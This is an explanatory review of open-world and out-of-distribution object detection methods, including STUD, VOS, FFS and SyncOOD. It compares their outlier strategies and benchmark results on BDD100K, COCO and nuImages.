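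*Towards Open World Object Detection* (Joseph, Khan and colleagues, 2021) argues that methods for image classification don't transfer easily to detection because ordinary training has already taught the detector to treat unknown objects as background.

### An extra class for finding unknown objects

In *open-world object detection*, the task that Joseph and colleagues introduced, a detector must find unknown objects and later learn some of them as new classes, when people supply the labels, without forgetting the old classes. *Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard test, which divides the 80 COCO classes into four groups of 20 and introduces one group at a time. Researchers report mAP for the known classes and *unknown recall*, the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector finds and marks as unknown.

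Detectors in this field are usually given an extra class for unknown objects. An energy threshold can't recover a deer that the detector has learned to treat as background. If the deer is labelled in training with a box and the extra class, the detector learns to locate it as well as classify it as unknown.

Ilyas and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on street scenes containing artificial objects, each with a box and the label "unknown", and tested it on real road hazards. It found 85.2% of the hazards in RoadObstacle, compared with 2.9% for VOS, and 64.6% of those in LostAndFound, compared with 17.3%. In these tests, the extra class clearly carried over from artificial outliers to real objects, which some researchers had doubted would happen.

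Despite the gain, the detector produced 471 false boxes alongside its 474 correct ones in RoadObstacle, and its mAP on known classes was 40.6%, compared with 42.2% for a detector trained only on known objects. The comparison with VOS is also somewhat unfair, because VOS was designed for a different task, judging boxes that already exist.

Ilyas and colleagues knew where their artificial objects were, but in ordinary training images nobody has marked the unknown objects. Most open-world methods therefore pick unlabelled regions that probably contain an object and train on them as if someone had labelled them "unknown". These guessed labels are called *pseudo-labels*, and *NEST* (2026) still lists their use as one of the three main approaches.

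The first such method was ORE, by Joseph and colleagues. It takes the proposals that don't overlap any labelled object, ranks them by objectness and labels the top few "unknown". Their first test used the 20 Pascal VOC classes as the known classes. An ordinary Faster R-CNN gave a known label to 13,396 unknown objects, and ORE reduced this to 8,234.

Most of that improvement came from another component, which compares a box's energy with the typical energies of known and unknown objects. Without this component, the count was 12,064. To learn the typical energies, ORE needs a set of images in which people have labelled the unknown objects. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) reports that ORE also kept training its detector on these images. ORE's success therefore comes partly from labels that an open-world detector isn't supposed to have.

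Ye, Xi and Luo (2026) left out the energy component for this reason when they compared ORE with other open-world methods in *OW-DAR*. One version of the test keeps related classes, such as animals, in the same group. In the first stage of that version, ORE's unknown recall was 1.5%, while OW-DETR, a 2022 method, reached 5.7%. OW-DETR uses a transformer-based detector and takes its pseudo-labels from regions where the network's internal activity is strong.

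### How pseudo-labels go wrong

*UADet* (Cheng, Liu and Han, 2024) describes several ways such guesses fail. A region with high objectness may be plain grass or only a bear's head, and the latter teaches the detector that a head is a complete object. Other unknown objects never get a pseudo-label because they overlap a labelled one. A tennis racket lies partly inside the box of the person holding it, so ORE's rule skips it and training continues to treat it as background. This gap is serious because people often hold, wear or sit on objects the detector doesn't know.

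Their method, UADet, replaces the yes-or-no guess with a graded one. For every proposal that doesn't match a known object, the target probability of "unknown" is

$$o\,(1-u)$$

where $o$ is the objectness score and $u$ is the overlap with the nearest labelled box. The rest of the probability goes to background. If the racket has an objectness of 0.9 and overlaps the player's box by 0.2, its target is 0.72 unknown and 0.28 background. A patch of grass with an objectness of 0.1 and no overlap gets only 0.1 unknown.

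Most of the detector's ability to find unknown objects comes from objectness. In a test with Pascal VOC classes as known and 20 other COCO classes as unknown, objectness alone gave an unknown recall of 58.6%, and adding the overlap term raised it to 59.0%. The overlap term also raised the average precision for unknown objects from 10.4% to 15.1% and the mAP for known ones from 58.1% to 59.1%, so it seems to help more by preventing bad labels than by finding new objects.

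UADet still relies on an objectness score that the detector learned from known classes. Ye and colleagues argue that this biases the pseudo-labels, so that unknown objects that look like a known class tend to be labelled as that class, and very different ones tend to be labelled as background.

OW-DAR looks for objects without using the labels. It hides random parts of the feature map and trains a small network to fill them in. Roads and skies are repetitive and easy to reconstruct, while objects usually produce larger errors. OW-DAR fits one statistical distribution to the errors of objects and another to those of background. It then uses the relative likelihood of a region's error under the two distributions as a graded label. Its recall of unknown objects was 52.1%, compared with 1.5% for ORE in the same test.

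Yavuz and Güney (2024), in *O1O*, found that noisy pseudo-labels also noticeably lowered accuracy on known objects, so they use pseudo-labels only to teach the detector where objects are. To decide whether an object is unknown, their method subtracts the summed probabilities of the known classes from 1 and applies a threshold that keeps 95% of known objects, much as STUD does. The detector therefore benefits from training on the boxes, while its rejection rule doesn't depend on what the pseudo-labelled objects looked like.

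The problem gets worse if annotators missed some known objects, because an unlabelled car can then become an example of "unknown". *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) addresses this by recovering labels for the missed objects and then separating their features from those of unknown ones.

Heo, Park and Park (2026), in *Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection*, combine pseudo-labels with energy. They criticise earlier energy losses, including STUD's, for modelling only the known classes. Such a loss pushes everything else away from those classes, but it doesn't separate an unknown object, such as a billboard, from background, such as a patch of sky. A detector must make that separation to find unknown objects. It matters less for STUD, which judges boxes that the detector has already output, few of which show plain sky.

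DEUS computes one energy from a fixed set of directions in feature space reserved for known objects and another from a set reserved for unknown ones. Training pushes the difference between the two energies past a margin on one side for known objects and on the other for pseudo-labelled unknowns, and leaves background in between. In a version of the test that mixes related classes across the groups, this raised unknown recall from 36.8% to 65.1% in the first stage, while mAP on known classes barely changed. The training loss is also a squared hinge loss, so the weak result of the hinge loss in the STUD experiments doesn't rule out margins in general.

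A detector that finds more unknown objects doesn't necessarily mislabel fewer of them as known. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, OW-DETR had a higher unknown recall than ORE but gave a known label to 12,721 unknown objects, compared with ORE's 2,486. OW-DAR improved on both measures, with 1,352 such errors. Cheng and colleagues compared UADet with OpenDet, an earlier detector that doesn't use pseudo-labels. UADet had an unknown recall of 59.0%, compared with OpenDet's 37.7%, but it gave a known label to only slightly fewer unknown objects (10,186, compared with 10,758).

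## What did the experiments with video find?

In 2022, Du and colleagues used STUD to train one detector on BDD100K and another on YouTube-VIS, then tested both on still images of objects outside their class lists. The BDD100K detector learned eight classes (pedestrian, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle), and the YouTube-VIS detector learned 40, 28 of them animals.

The unknown objects came from COCO and from nuImages, a collection of street images taken from cars. Du and colleagues kept only images whose labels didn't overlap with the detector's classes. That left 1,914 COCO images and 2,100 nuImages images for the BDD100K detector, and 28,922 COCO images and 2,100 nuImages images for the YouTube-VIS detector. The known objects came from held-out frames of the video collection the detector was trained on.

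Both detectors were Faster R-CNNs with a ResNet-50 *backbone*, the stack of convolutional layers that turns an image into a feature map. Du and colleagues ran STUD three times and reported the standard deviations.

### Results on driving footage

The experiments compared STUD with eight other methods. Five of these compute a score from an ordinary detector without retraining it. They include softmax confidence, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a box's feature vector lies from the average vector of the nearest known class, allowing for the normal spread of the features. The Gram matrix method, also in this group, checks whether features occur together in unusual combinations.

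The other three methods change the training. CSI adds a task with rotated copies of the known objects, and the GAN method uses a second network to generate images that serve as outliers. The table leaves out ODIN and Generalized ODIN, two refinements of softmax confidence that never came first. All the detectors in the table were trained on BDD100K.

| Method | FPR95: COCO | FPR95: nuImages | AUROC: COCO | AUROC: nuImages | mAP |
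|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 90.11 | 93.98 | 66.32 | 59.21 | 31.0 |
| Energy score | 78.36 | 86.02 | 73.75 | 67.08 | 31.0 |
| Gram matrices | 68.78 | 82.60 | 66.13 | 71.56 | 31.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.06 | 79.02 | 79.95 | 68.94 | 31.0 |
| CSI | 69.38 | 80.06 | 80.85 | 72.59 | 29.8 |
| GAN | 67.95 | 88.53 | 78.33 | 66.50 | 30.1 |
| STUD | 52.18 | 77.57 | 85.67 | 75.67 | 30.5 |

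STUD is best compared with the energy score, because both methods rank boxes by the same quantity and differ only in how the detector was trained. Training with outliers lowered FPR95 by 26 points on COCO and by 8 on nuImages. On COCO, STUD also beat the best alternative, the Mahalanobis distance, by almost 11 points.

On nuImages, STUD led the Mahalanobis distance by only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance because STUD's own results had a standard deviation of 3.0 across runs. The AUROC result is more convincing because STUD led CSI by 3.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.7.

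At a threshold that keeps 95% of known objects, the STUD detector still accepted about half of the wrong labels on COCO and more than three quarters of those on nuImages. In Du and colleagues' example pictures, the detector still gives some unknown objects, such as rocks, a known label after training with STUD, although with lower confidence.

Two of the alternatives, ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, normally alter the input image slightly before scoring it, in a direction that tends to separate known from unknown objects. Du and colleagues switched this alteration off because the direction comes from gradients, which can't pass through the step where Faster R-CNN crops out each region. This was reasonable, but the full Mahalanobis method might have come closer to STUD.

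Using video to teach the detector to reject unknown objects lowered its mAP on known objects only slightly, from 31.0 for the ordinary detector to 30.5. Training on four graphics cards took 10.1 hours instead of 9.1. CSI took 15.3 hours, and its mAP was more than a point below the ordinary detector's.

### Results on YouTube-VIS

STUD's absolute results were worse on YouTube-VIS, with an FPR95 of 79.82 and an AUROC of 75.55 on COCO, and 76.93 and 71.48 on nuImages. The energy score on an ordinary detector had an FPR95 of about 92 on both, so training with outliers again helped, lowering FPR95 by 12 points on COCO and 15 on nuImages. STUD's mAP was 24.5, within about a standard deviation of the ordinary detector's 24.8.

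CSI was the strongest alternative. On COCO, its FPR95 was within 0.4 points of STUD's (80.21), but on nuImages STUD led by about 8 points. In the BDD100K results, by contrast, STUD's lead was large on COCO and small on nuImages.

One possible explanation is the type of scene. nuImages shows streets, as BDD100K does, while COCO's everyday photographs are probably closer to YouTube-VIS. With both video datasets, STUD's lead in FPR95 was large when the unknown objects came from a different type of scene and small when the scenes were similar. If that pattern is real, it is disappointing, because STUD mines nearby frames to teach the detector about unknown objects in familiar surroundings. But the pattern rests on four comparisons, and the leads in AUROC differ much less.

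The YouTube-VIS figures also may not be fully reproducible. Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023), in *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, list STUD with the same backbone at an FPR95 of 83.93 on COCO, apparently from their own run. That is 4 points worse than the original result, although the three original runs had a standard deviation of only 0.2. With the higher figure, STUD would fall behind CSI. Differences in hardware or software versions can cause gaps like this, which don't show up in repeated runs in one laboratory.

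### A different backbone

Du and colleagues repeated the comparison with RegNetX-4.0GF, a newer backbone. The table gives FPR95 for detectors trained on BDD100K.

| Method | COCO: ResNet-50 | COCO: RegNetX | nuImages: ResNet-50 | nuImages: RegNetX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 78.36 | 64.79 | 86.02 | 81.62 |
| Gram matrices | 68.78 | 63.96 | 82.60 | 63.61 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.06 | 54.02 | 79.02 | 79.85 |
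| CSI | 69.38 | 52.98 | 80.06 | 80.00 |
| STUD | 52.18 | 52.51 | 77.57 | 79.75 |

On COCO, the new backbone improved the energy score's result by 14 points and CSI's by 16, but it did not improve STUD's. STUD's 11-point lead over the best alternative shrank to half a point (52.51 for STUD and 52.98 for CSI, where lower is better). Du and colleagues report no standard deviations for this backbone, but the standard deviation with ResNet-50 was 2.2, so a half-point lead is little evidence that STUD is better.

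With the RegNetX backbone, STUD still lowers FPR95 on COCO by 12 points compared with the energy score alone, but its benefit in AUROC falls to 5.3 points, from 11.9 with ResNet-50. The RegNetX detector seems to have learned from ordinary training part of what STUD taught the ResNet-50 detector. A developer who wants fewer wrong labels might therefore gain about as much from a better backbone and a good score as from mining video.

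With the RegNetX backbone, the Gram matrix method had by far the best FPR95 on nuImages, at 63.61 against STUD's 79.75. This contradicts the paper's text, which describes STUD as better than the alternatives with this backbone too. The 63.61 could be a copying error, because every other method did at least 12 points worse on nuImages than on COCO, while the Gram matrix method did equally well on both.

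If the figure is correct, FPR95 and AUROC rank the two methods in opposite order on nuImages. At the usual 95% threshold, the Gram matrices rejected 36% of the unknown detections and STUD rejected only 20%, but the Gram matrices' AUROC was only 67.47, compared with 76.55 for STUD. For an AUROC that low, the Gram matrices must have ranked the remaining 64% no better than chance, while STUD ranked the detections it missed noticeably better. The Gram matrices would still be the better choice here for a system that uses the 95% threshold.

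STUD did better on YouTube-VIS. With RegNetX, its FPR95 was 1.3 points lower than CSI's on COCO and 8 points lower on nuImages. Its mAP was slightly higher than the ordinary detector's on both video collections.

### Which proposals make useful outliers?

The remaining experiments all use BDD100K and ResNet-50, and each changes one part of the mining. The first changes the energy filter, which normally keeps the middle fifth of each reference frame's proposals. Du and colleagues tried keeping the other fifths instead, and using no filter at all.

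| Proposals used, from lowest to highest energy | FPR95: COCO | FPR95: nuImages | AUROC: COCO | AUROC: nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62.23 | 83.54 | 82.87 | 72.29 |
| 0–20% | 61.41 | 82.33 | 83.66 | 74.86 |
| 20–40% | 57.73 | 82.13 | 85.43 | 74.09 |
| 40–60% | 52.18 | 77.57 | 85.67 | 75.67 |
| 60–80% | 62.29 | 85.12 | 83.47 | 73.44 |
| 80–100% | 65.86 | 88.47 | 82.46 | 72.50 |

The middle fifth did best on every measure, although its lead over the 20–40% band in AUROC on COCO was well within the noise. The highest-energy fifth did worst on nearly every measure, which fits the idea that patches of sky and road are too easy for the detector to learn much from.

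Training with the lowest-energy fifth of the proposals beat the unfiltered version and both high-energy bands on all four measures, and mAP dropped only from 30.5 to 30.2. This result is harder to explain, because that fifth should contain the most cars and pedestrians, so training the detector to reject blends of these proposals should harm it most.

This may be because a blend of known objects is itself a usable outlier. As the earlier example with a car and a pedestrian showed, a mixture of two known objects can have a clearly higher energy than either one. Or so many proposals may pass the objectness threshold that even the lowest fifth contains plenty of billboards. Du and colleagues don't report what the bands contain, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If the first is, STUD depends less on finding real unknown objects than its description suggests.

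Du and colleagues also replaced the blend with simpler outliers. Three versions each use one proposal from a reference frame, chosen at random, by its distance from the known object, or for its mild energy. A fourth uses "negative" proposals, the unlabelled regions that ORE picks as unknowns. A fifth, Mixup, blends the pixels of known objects. The last adds Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the features of known objects.

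| Outliers | AUROC: COCO | AUROC: nuImages | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (energy score only) | 73.75 | 67.08 | 31.0 |
| Random object | 79.61 | 70.42 | 30.3 |
| Negative proposal | 80.94 | 72.92 | 30.0 |
| Mixup of known objects | 81.76 | 70.17 | 27.6 |
| Farthest object | 83.04 | 71.38 | 30.2 |
| Object with mild energy | 83.60 | 71.24 | 30.3 |
| Known object plus noise | 83.64 | 71.50 | 30.3 |
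| STUD's blend | 85.67 | 75.67 | 30.5 |

Every kind of outlier, even objects picked at random, worked much better than none. Choosing the objects by distance or energy added another 3 to 4 points on COCO, but only about 1 on nuImages.

STUD's exponential weights probably don't collapse completely onto a single candidate, at least not most of the time. If they did, each artificial unknown would be a copy of the farthest candidate, and STUD should perform about as well as the version that uses the farthest object. STUD was 2.6 points better than that version on COCO and 4.3 points better on nuImages.

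The noise result weakens the case for STUD the most. Adding random numbers to a car's features worked as well as using a carefully chosen real object from the footage, and it requires no video, no proposals from other frames and no filter. Du and colleagues rightly call noise "relatively simple", and that simplicity is an advantage for a developer.

### One frame or several, near or far

STUD normally uses three nearby reference frames. AUROC on COCO fell by 5.24 points, to about 80.4, when STUD used only one, and to 80.35 when it used three drawn from anywhere in the video.

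Both results are below the 83.64 achieved with noise. The single-frame version is also about 3 points below the version that uses one mild-energy object without blending. So blending the candidates from one frame seems to be worse than not blending, and STUD beats the simpler methods only when it blends several frames that are close together.

Taken at face value, this result is the best evidence that video matters, because an ordinary collection of photographs can't provide three views of one street taken within a second or two of each other. The whole-video version also used three frames, so its result suggests that using three frames isn't enough by itself.

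It is less clear why nearby frames help. Du and colleagues attribute the benefit of using three frames to diversity, but frames from the whole 40-second video did much worse, even though they should be more diverse. Their explanation is that distant frames show different scenes, so the unknowns they provide are too easy to recognise. Performance also drops with more than three frames, which they suspect is due to redundancy.

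Each explanation is plausible, but they are at odds with each other, and no experiment tests any of them separately. The benefit of the extra nearby frames is particularly hard to explain. If all three frames show the same billboard, street light and shop sign, the weighted average of nine candidates should be almost the same as the average of three. The extra frames would then have to help through small changes in viewpoint, or because different proposals survive the filter in each frame.

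The drop for distant frames suggests that even frames from another part of the same drive can be too different. If so, raw footage from another city or another camera may be worse.

### How much of the gain comes from video?

On COCO, STUD raised AUROC by 11.9 points over the same detector trained without outliers. Using noise as the outliers raised it by 9.9 points, so STUD added 2.0 points beyond noise, about a sixth of its total gain. On nuImages, STUD raised AUROC by 8.6 points and noise raised it by 4.4, so STUD's mining added 4.2 points, about half of the gain.

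These differences are several times the run-to-run standard deviation of STUD's results (0.6 on COCO and 0.7 on nuImages), so they probably aren't due to chance. Mining also adds more on nuImages, which consists of street images. This is encouraging because the method's reasoning predicts a larger benefit there, since the mined outliers come from street scenes and noise contains no information about streets.

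But STUD's advantage over noise is sensitive to the loss weight $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 0.04 or 0.06 instead of 0.05, STUD's AUROC was 84.0 or 84.6 on COCO and 72.1 or 72.6 on nuImages, at most about a point better than noise. At 0.03, STUD was slightly worse than noise on both. Noise might also do better or worse at other weights, but Du and colleagues report it at only one setting and don't say how strong the noise was or whether they tried to optimise it.

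The weight also affects how STUD compares with other methods. On nuImages, STUD beat the Mahalanobis distance's FPR95 of 79.02 only at the chosen weight, where it scored 77.57. At the other four weights, it scored between 84 and 86. On COCO, STUD beat the Mahalanobis distance at four of the five weights.

Du and colleagues measured all of this on the same COCO and nuImages images as the main results, and they mention no separate set of unknown objects for choosing the settings. The energy band, loss weight and number of frames they adopted were each the best of those they tried. If they chose them using these measurements, the main results are somewhat too favourable. A developer who has to choose the settings without access to the unknown objects the detector will encounter should expect worse results.

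Even the 2- and 4-point gains can't be credited to video alone, because STUD both takes its material from other frames and blends several candidates, while the noise version does neither. Du and colleagues could have separated the two effects by applying the same blend to candidates from the key frame or from unrelated photographs, but they ran neither experiment. The single-frame version is the closest test, since a frame from a second or so earlier is almost the same image. Its poor result suggests that blending without several frames isn't enough.

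Most of STUD's gain on COCO, and around half of it on nuImages, probably comes from training the detector to give a high energy to almost anything that isn't a known object. Video seems to add a few more points with the ResNet-50 backbone and well-chosen settings. Whether it adds anything with RegNetX is unknown, because Du and colleagues didn't repeat the noise experiment with that backbone.

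## Do invented or hand-picked unknowns work as well as those from video?

In the STUD experiments, adding random noise to the features of known objects gave much of the benefit of mining video. A better-designed artificial outlier might match or beat video, and it would also work for detectors trained on still photographs. Researchers have computed outliers from the features of the known classes, used image generators to paint outliers into pictures, and selected photographs of objects that resemble the known classes.

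Kumar and colleagues compared their method, FFS (Flow Feature Synthesis), directly with STUD, and the two performed about equally well. The other methods below were tested with different class lists, test images or measures, so they can only be compared with STUD indirectly.

### Sampling the edge of each class

VOS, the source of STUD's training loss, computes its outliers from the labelled objects alone. It treats the feature vectors of each known class as a cloud with the shape of a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on the class average $\mu_k$. All classes share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how widely the features spread in each direction and how they vary together. With $m$ features, the probability density of class $k$ at a point $v$ is

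$$p_k(v) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{m/2}\,|\Sigma|^{1/2}}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}(v-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu_k)}$$

VOS draws random points from this distribution and keeps only those with a density below a small limit. The exponent contains the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class average, so these outliers are unusually far from that average, given how much the features usually vary.

The features change as the network learns, so VOS keeps a queue of recent objects for each class and re-estimates the averages and the covariance at every training step. It takes the features from the layer just before the class scores, which means one linear step turns an outlier into class scores, and the energy is computed from those.

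A VOS outlier is essentially a class average plus noise shaped to match the real variation of the features, so it is a refined version of the noise outliers in the STUD experiments. When Du and colleagues trained VOS on BDD100K and tested it on COCO, FPR95 was 44.3%, compared with 60.1% for the energy score on an ordinary detector. AUROC rose from 77.5% to 86.9%.

STUD's gains were larger on its own version of this test, but its ordinary detector had more room to improve, and the class lists and training images were different. These results therefore don't show which method is better.

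VOS may pick an outlier for one class that is ordinary for another. Suppose there is only one feature, which averages 0 for cars and 4 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A value of 3 is rare for a car (density 0.004), so VOS may pick it as an outlier. But it's ordinary for a truck (density 0.24), so training on it would teach the detector to reject trucks. This should happen less often with many features, because a vector can then be unusual for a car in many ways that don't make it look like a truck.

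To measure how much this matters, Kumar and colleagues built a variant called VOS+. It computes each outlier's density under every class and discards the outlier if another class fits it better than the class it came from. The table shows results using a RegNetX backbone and the Pascal VOC classes as the known classes. The unknown objects come from COCO and OpenImages, another large collection of labelled photographs.

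| Method | FPR95: COCO | FPR95: OpenImages | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.22 | 52.74 | 2.43 |
| VOS+ | 45.59 | 47.96 | 7.38 |
| FFS | 44.15 | 45.08 | 2.18 |

The extra check accounts for nearly two thirds of FFS's improvement over VOS on both sets, so overlapping classes seem to be a real problem. The evidence from OpenImages is weaker than it looks, however, because Du and colleagues' original result for VOS with this backbone was 48.33, almost the same as VOS+. On COCO, their original result was 47.77, which still leaves an improvement of 2 to 3 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.

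### One distribution for all classes

FFS avoids the problem by fitting a single distribution to the known objects of all classes together. A Gaussian would be too simple, because the classes form separate clusters. FFS instead uses a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that can be run forwards or backwards. The forward direction turns a feature vector $l$ into a vector $z = f(l)$ of the same length. Training adjusts the network until the $z$ vectors of the known objects follow a standard Gaussian, with an average of zero and the same spread in every direction. FFS can then create artificial feature vectors by drawing random vectors from this Gaussian and running the network backwards on them.

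A flow also gives the exact density of any feature vector:

$$p(l) = p(f(l)) \cdot \left|\det J\right|$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and its determinant measures how much the flow stretches the space around $l$. If the flow doubles the volume of a small region, it halves the density there.

To make an outlier, FFS generates a batch of artificial vectors, 200 in one set of tests, and keeps the one with the lowest density. If the flow fits well, only about one in 200 real known objects has a density that low. Keeping more vectors from the same batch made the results worse, presumably because the extra ones resembled ordinary known objects. Generating many more candidates eventually made the results worse too, because the lowest-density vector then lies so far from the known classes that it does little to mark where they end.

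FFS uses the same kind of energy loss as VOS. Unlike the STUD algorithm, it has a warm-up period in which the flow learns from known objects before any outliers enter the training.

### FFS against STUD

Kumar and colleagues trained FFS on the same video collections as STUD, but FFS treats the frames as separate images. In each row of the table, the first dataset supplied the training videos and the second supplied the unknown objects.

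| Test | FPR95: STUD | FPR95: FFS | AUROC: STUD | AUROC: FFS | mAP: STUD | mAP: FFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K, nuImages (RegNetX) | 79.75 | 76.68 | 76.55 | 77.53 | 32.3 | 36.2 |
| YouTube-VIS, COCO (RegNetX) | 81.14 | 83.06 | 74.82 | 76.37 | 27.2 | 27.6 |
| YouTube-VIS, COCO (ResNet-50) | 83.93 | 81.90 | 74.54 | 76.35 | 24.4 | 25.1 |

FFS has the better AUROC in all three rows, by 1 to 2 points. The FPR95 results are mixed. With RegNetX, FFS was 3 points better on nuImages but 2 points worse on COCO, though Kumar and colleagues describe the COCO result as an improvement too. They report no standard deviations for FFS, but STUD's FPR95 on nuImages varied by 3 points between runs with ResNet-50, so a 3-point lead could be chance.

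The last row uses Kumar and colleagues' figures for STUD, which are worse than those originally reported. Compared with the original figures, FFS is 2 points worse on FPR95 and less than a point better on AUROC.

The bigger problem with the BDD100K row is that the two detectors probably differ in more than their outliers. FFS has an mAP of 36.2, compared with 32.3 for STUD and 32.0 for an ordinary detector with the same backbone. Training with outliers doesn't normally improve the detection of known objects this much. On Pascal VOC, FFS raised mAP by less than half a point.

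The training times suggest the same thing. On BDD100K, FFS took 2.7 hours and STUD took 11 on the same hardware. Mining explains only a small part of that gap, since it added about an hour in Du and colleagues' own measurements. A shorter training schedule for FFS would explain it better. On YouTube-VIS, where the mAPs are close, the times are also closer, at 8.2 hours for FFS and 11.3 for STUD.

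Kumar and colleagues also report only two of the four pairings of videos and unknown objects. One of the missing pairs is BDD100K with COCO, where STUD had its largest lead over other methods with ResNet-50. A fair test would train both methods with identical settings on all four pairs. Until then, the best reading is that outliers computed from the known classes work about as well as those mined from video, and are more convenient because they need no reference frames.

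### Distorting the features of known objects

Two methods from 2023 make outliers by altering real features instead of sampling new ones. Wu and Deng's *Discriminating Known from Unknown Objects via Structure-Enhanced Recurrent Variational AutoEncoder* uses a network that encodes an image's feature map and then decodes it. The encoder receives the features tagged "known", and the decoder receives the code tagged "unknown". Training pushes the output to differ from the original features, but a second pass must be able to recover them from it, so the outlier can't become arbitrary.

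SR-VAE lowered FPR95 from VOS's 44.3% to 32.2% with known classes from BDD100K and unknowns from COCO. The new outliers account for only 5 of those 12 points. The rest came from a filter that sharpens edges in the feature map and from training on varied copies of the known objects' features.

The other method is simpler. In *Deep Feature Deblurring Diffusion for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects*, Wu, Chen and Deng blurred the feature map five times, replacing each cell with a weighted average of its neighbours. The blurred features of a car still resemble a car's but lack the details that identify it. Blurring needs no training, and by itself it gave an FPR95 of 40.0%, better than VOS. The full method, DFDD, also trains a network to restore the lost detail and uses the restored features to strengthen the classifier, which lowered the FPR95 to 30.7%.

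A version of DFDD that used noise instead of blur did worse, at 50.6%. The paper's explanation is that noise destroys the structure of the features and puts the outliers too far from the known classes. As in the STUD experiments, noise was still much better than no outliers (60.1%).

Both papers leave STUD out of their comparisons because it learns from "auxiliary" video. This description doesn't quite fit STUD's experiments, where the reference frames seem to come from the same labelled videos as the key frames. The exclusion makes more sense for Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs with no neighbouring frames to search.

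### Painting unknown objects into photographs

Early attempts to generate whole pictures as outliers used a GAN, and in the STUD experiments this did worse than mining. Du and colleagues argued for working with features instead of pixels. Image generators have since become much better. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?*, used one to paint unknown objects into the training photographs themselves. Their method, SyncOOD, has four steps:

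1. The language model GPT-4 receives the name of a known class and lists objects of similar size and use that are not on the class list. For "person", the example in the prompt gives "mannequin", "sculpture" and "scarecrows".
2. The image generator Stable Diffusion erases a known object and paints one of the listed objects in its place, leaving the rest of the picture alone.
3. SAM, a model that traces the outlines of objects, finds the new object's exact box. SyncOOD drops the picture if this box differs too much from the old one.
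4. The detector computes features for the new object and the one it replaced. SyncOOD keeps the pair only if the two are similar but not nearly identical, because a very high similarity often means that the edit failed.

SyncOOD then trains a small separate network to tell known objects from painted ones, using features from several layers of the already trained detector. The detector doesn't change, so its mAP stays the same.

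The table compares SyncOOD with the earlier methods on unknown objects from COCO. SAFE trains a similar add-on network, but its outliers come from photographs altered with adversarial noise, small changes designed to mislead the detector.

| Method | BDD100K: FPR95 | BDD100K: AUROC | Pascal VOC: FPR95 | Pascal VOC: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers | 60.06 | 77.48 | 56.89 | 83.69 |
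| VOS | 44.27 | 86.87 | 47.53 | 88.70 |
| SR-VAE | 32.23 | 90.69 | 42.17 | 90.28 |
| DFDD | 30.71 | 90.74 | 41.34 | 90.79 |
| SAFE | 32.56 | 88.96 | 47.40 | 80.30 |
| SyncOOD | 22.67 | 95.44 | 36.44 | 86.52 |

On BDD100K, SyncOOD has about half the FPR95 of VOS. The painted objects explain only part of this improvement, because SAFE, which has a similar add-on network, achieves more than half of it using only altered photographs. SAFE is therefore the fairer comparison, and SyncOOD still beats it by 10 points.

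On Pascal VOC, SyncOOD has the best FPR95 but a lower AUROC than VOS, SR-VAE or DFDD. This is because it accepts fewer unknown objects at the usual threshold, but the ones it accepts look more familiar to the detector. The table's figures imply that the average unknown SyncOOD accepts looks at least as familiar as 28–37% of known detections, compared with 15–22% for DFDD. A stricter threshold would therefore do less to remove SyncOOD's mistakes.

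Liu and colleagues also tested whether an outlier needs familiar surroundings, which is one of the main reasons for taking outliers from nearby video frames. They trained on separately generated pictures of the same kinds of objects instead of painting the objects into existing scenes. On Pascal VOC and COCO, FPR95 was 52.0% with the separate pictures and 36.4% with the painted scenes. In another test, changing part of the background around a painted object noticeably altered the features extracted for that object.

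This supports STUD's reasoning better than any of the STUD experiments do. But the separate pictures probably also differed in the object's size and position, so the surroundings may not explain the whole gap.

### Painting hazards onto streets

SyncOOD checks only the boxes that a detector already outputs. Ilyas and colleagues used painted objects to teach the detector to find unknown objects as well, by adding an "unknown" class that sharply raised its recall of road hazards.

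ChatGPT generated a list of 90 objects that are unusual on a street, including deer, sofas and vacuum cleaners. Stable Diffusion then painted these into street photographs from nuImages, either over a known object or onto an empty stretch of road. This gave 10,702 images with 15,604 artificial unknowns.

The generator doesn't always paint what the prompt describes. Of the 9,952 cars it was supposed to replace, it repainted 1,307 as cars. Labelling those "unknown" would teach the detector to reject cars. Ilyas and colleagues found them with Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for objects matching a text description, and restored the original pictures. This raised the average precision for cars from 51.0% to 54.7%. They also removed the labels from places where the generator had painted nothing recognisable.

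Getting the boxes right mattered even more. Keeping the box of the original object instead of fitting a new one reduced average precision for unknown objects on RoadObstacle from 46.9% to 1.3%. This is probably because the painted objects often didn't fill the old boxes, so the detector learned to draw boxes of the wrong size. Average precision counts only boxes that overlap the object well. SyncOOD depends much less on exact boxes. Skipping its box correction worsened FPR95 on COCO by only 3 points.

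Ilyas and colleagues also tested how much unlabelled objects harm training. They removed the labels from 2,741 of the painted objects but left the objects in the images, so that training treated them as background. Average precision on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. Leaving those kinds of objects out of the training images lowered it only to 25.8%. Ordinary driving footage is full of unlabelled objects, so this effect probably limits any detector meant to find unknown objects.

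The best earlier entry on OoDIS, a benchmark for finding unusual objects in street scenes, was Grounding DINO with text prompts and no further training. The table gives average precision for unknown objects under COCO's strict overlap rule. The detectors trained with painted objects used images from both nuImages and Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes.

| Detector | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | Fishyscapes |
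|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, prompts only | 48.5 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| DINO-DETR (ResNet-50), painted objects | 48.8 | 26.9 | 35.3 |
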